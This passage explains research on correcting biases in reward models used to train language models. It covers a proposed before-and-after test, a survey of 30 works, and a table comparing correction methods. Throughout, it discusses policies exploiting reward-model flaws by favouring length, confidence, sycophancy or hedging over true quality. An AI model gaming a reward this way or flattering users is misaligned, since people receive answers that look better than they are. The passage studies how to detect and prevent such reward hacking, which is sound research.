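The proposed remedy is to test the reward model before and after the correction, using each version either to train a policy briefly or to pick the highest-scoring of several responses. Developers then compare the two sets of responses on true quality and on at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting policies.

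The paper surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve showed the quality of the policy's responses improving but didn't fully track the other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on policy quality.

This test can detect a shift only towards features on the developers' list, a limit the paper acknowledges. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is hard to find for open-ended requests.

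### Which corrections need the bias named in advance

The corrections differ in what developers have to know before they begin.

| Correction | What developers must supply | Evidence from policies |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a format, or giving it a separate output | The format and a way to detect it | Deletion didn't stop policies using more of it |
| Adding the feature to rejected responses | The feature, and evidence that the reward model overvalues it | None |
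| Penalising length | The feature and the size of the penalty | Shorter but less accurate answers |
| Reweighting by influence | A benchmark on which the bias causes errors | None |
| Borrowing responses from other prompts | Nothing about the bias | Better and shorter answers |
| Asking for reasons | Accurate reasons for at least some choices | Simulated robots only |

The first three corrections require someone to name the feature to correct for. Reweighting requires this indirectly, because someone has to build a benchmark that exposes the bias. Borrowed responses and reasons don't require a named feature. Neither does spreading comparisons evenly across the directions of an embedding, but that requires choosing a scale.

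Of these methods, borrowing responses has the best evidence for language models, but Liu and colleagues measured only quality and length in the trained policies, so confidence or sycophancy could have increased unnoticed. None of the methods gives the reward model information it lacks. In the hedging example, the reward model can't detect correctness, so removing the reward for hedging would make it score a hedged wrong answer the same as a direct correct one, instead of higher.
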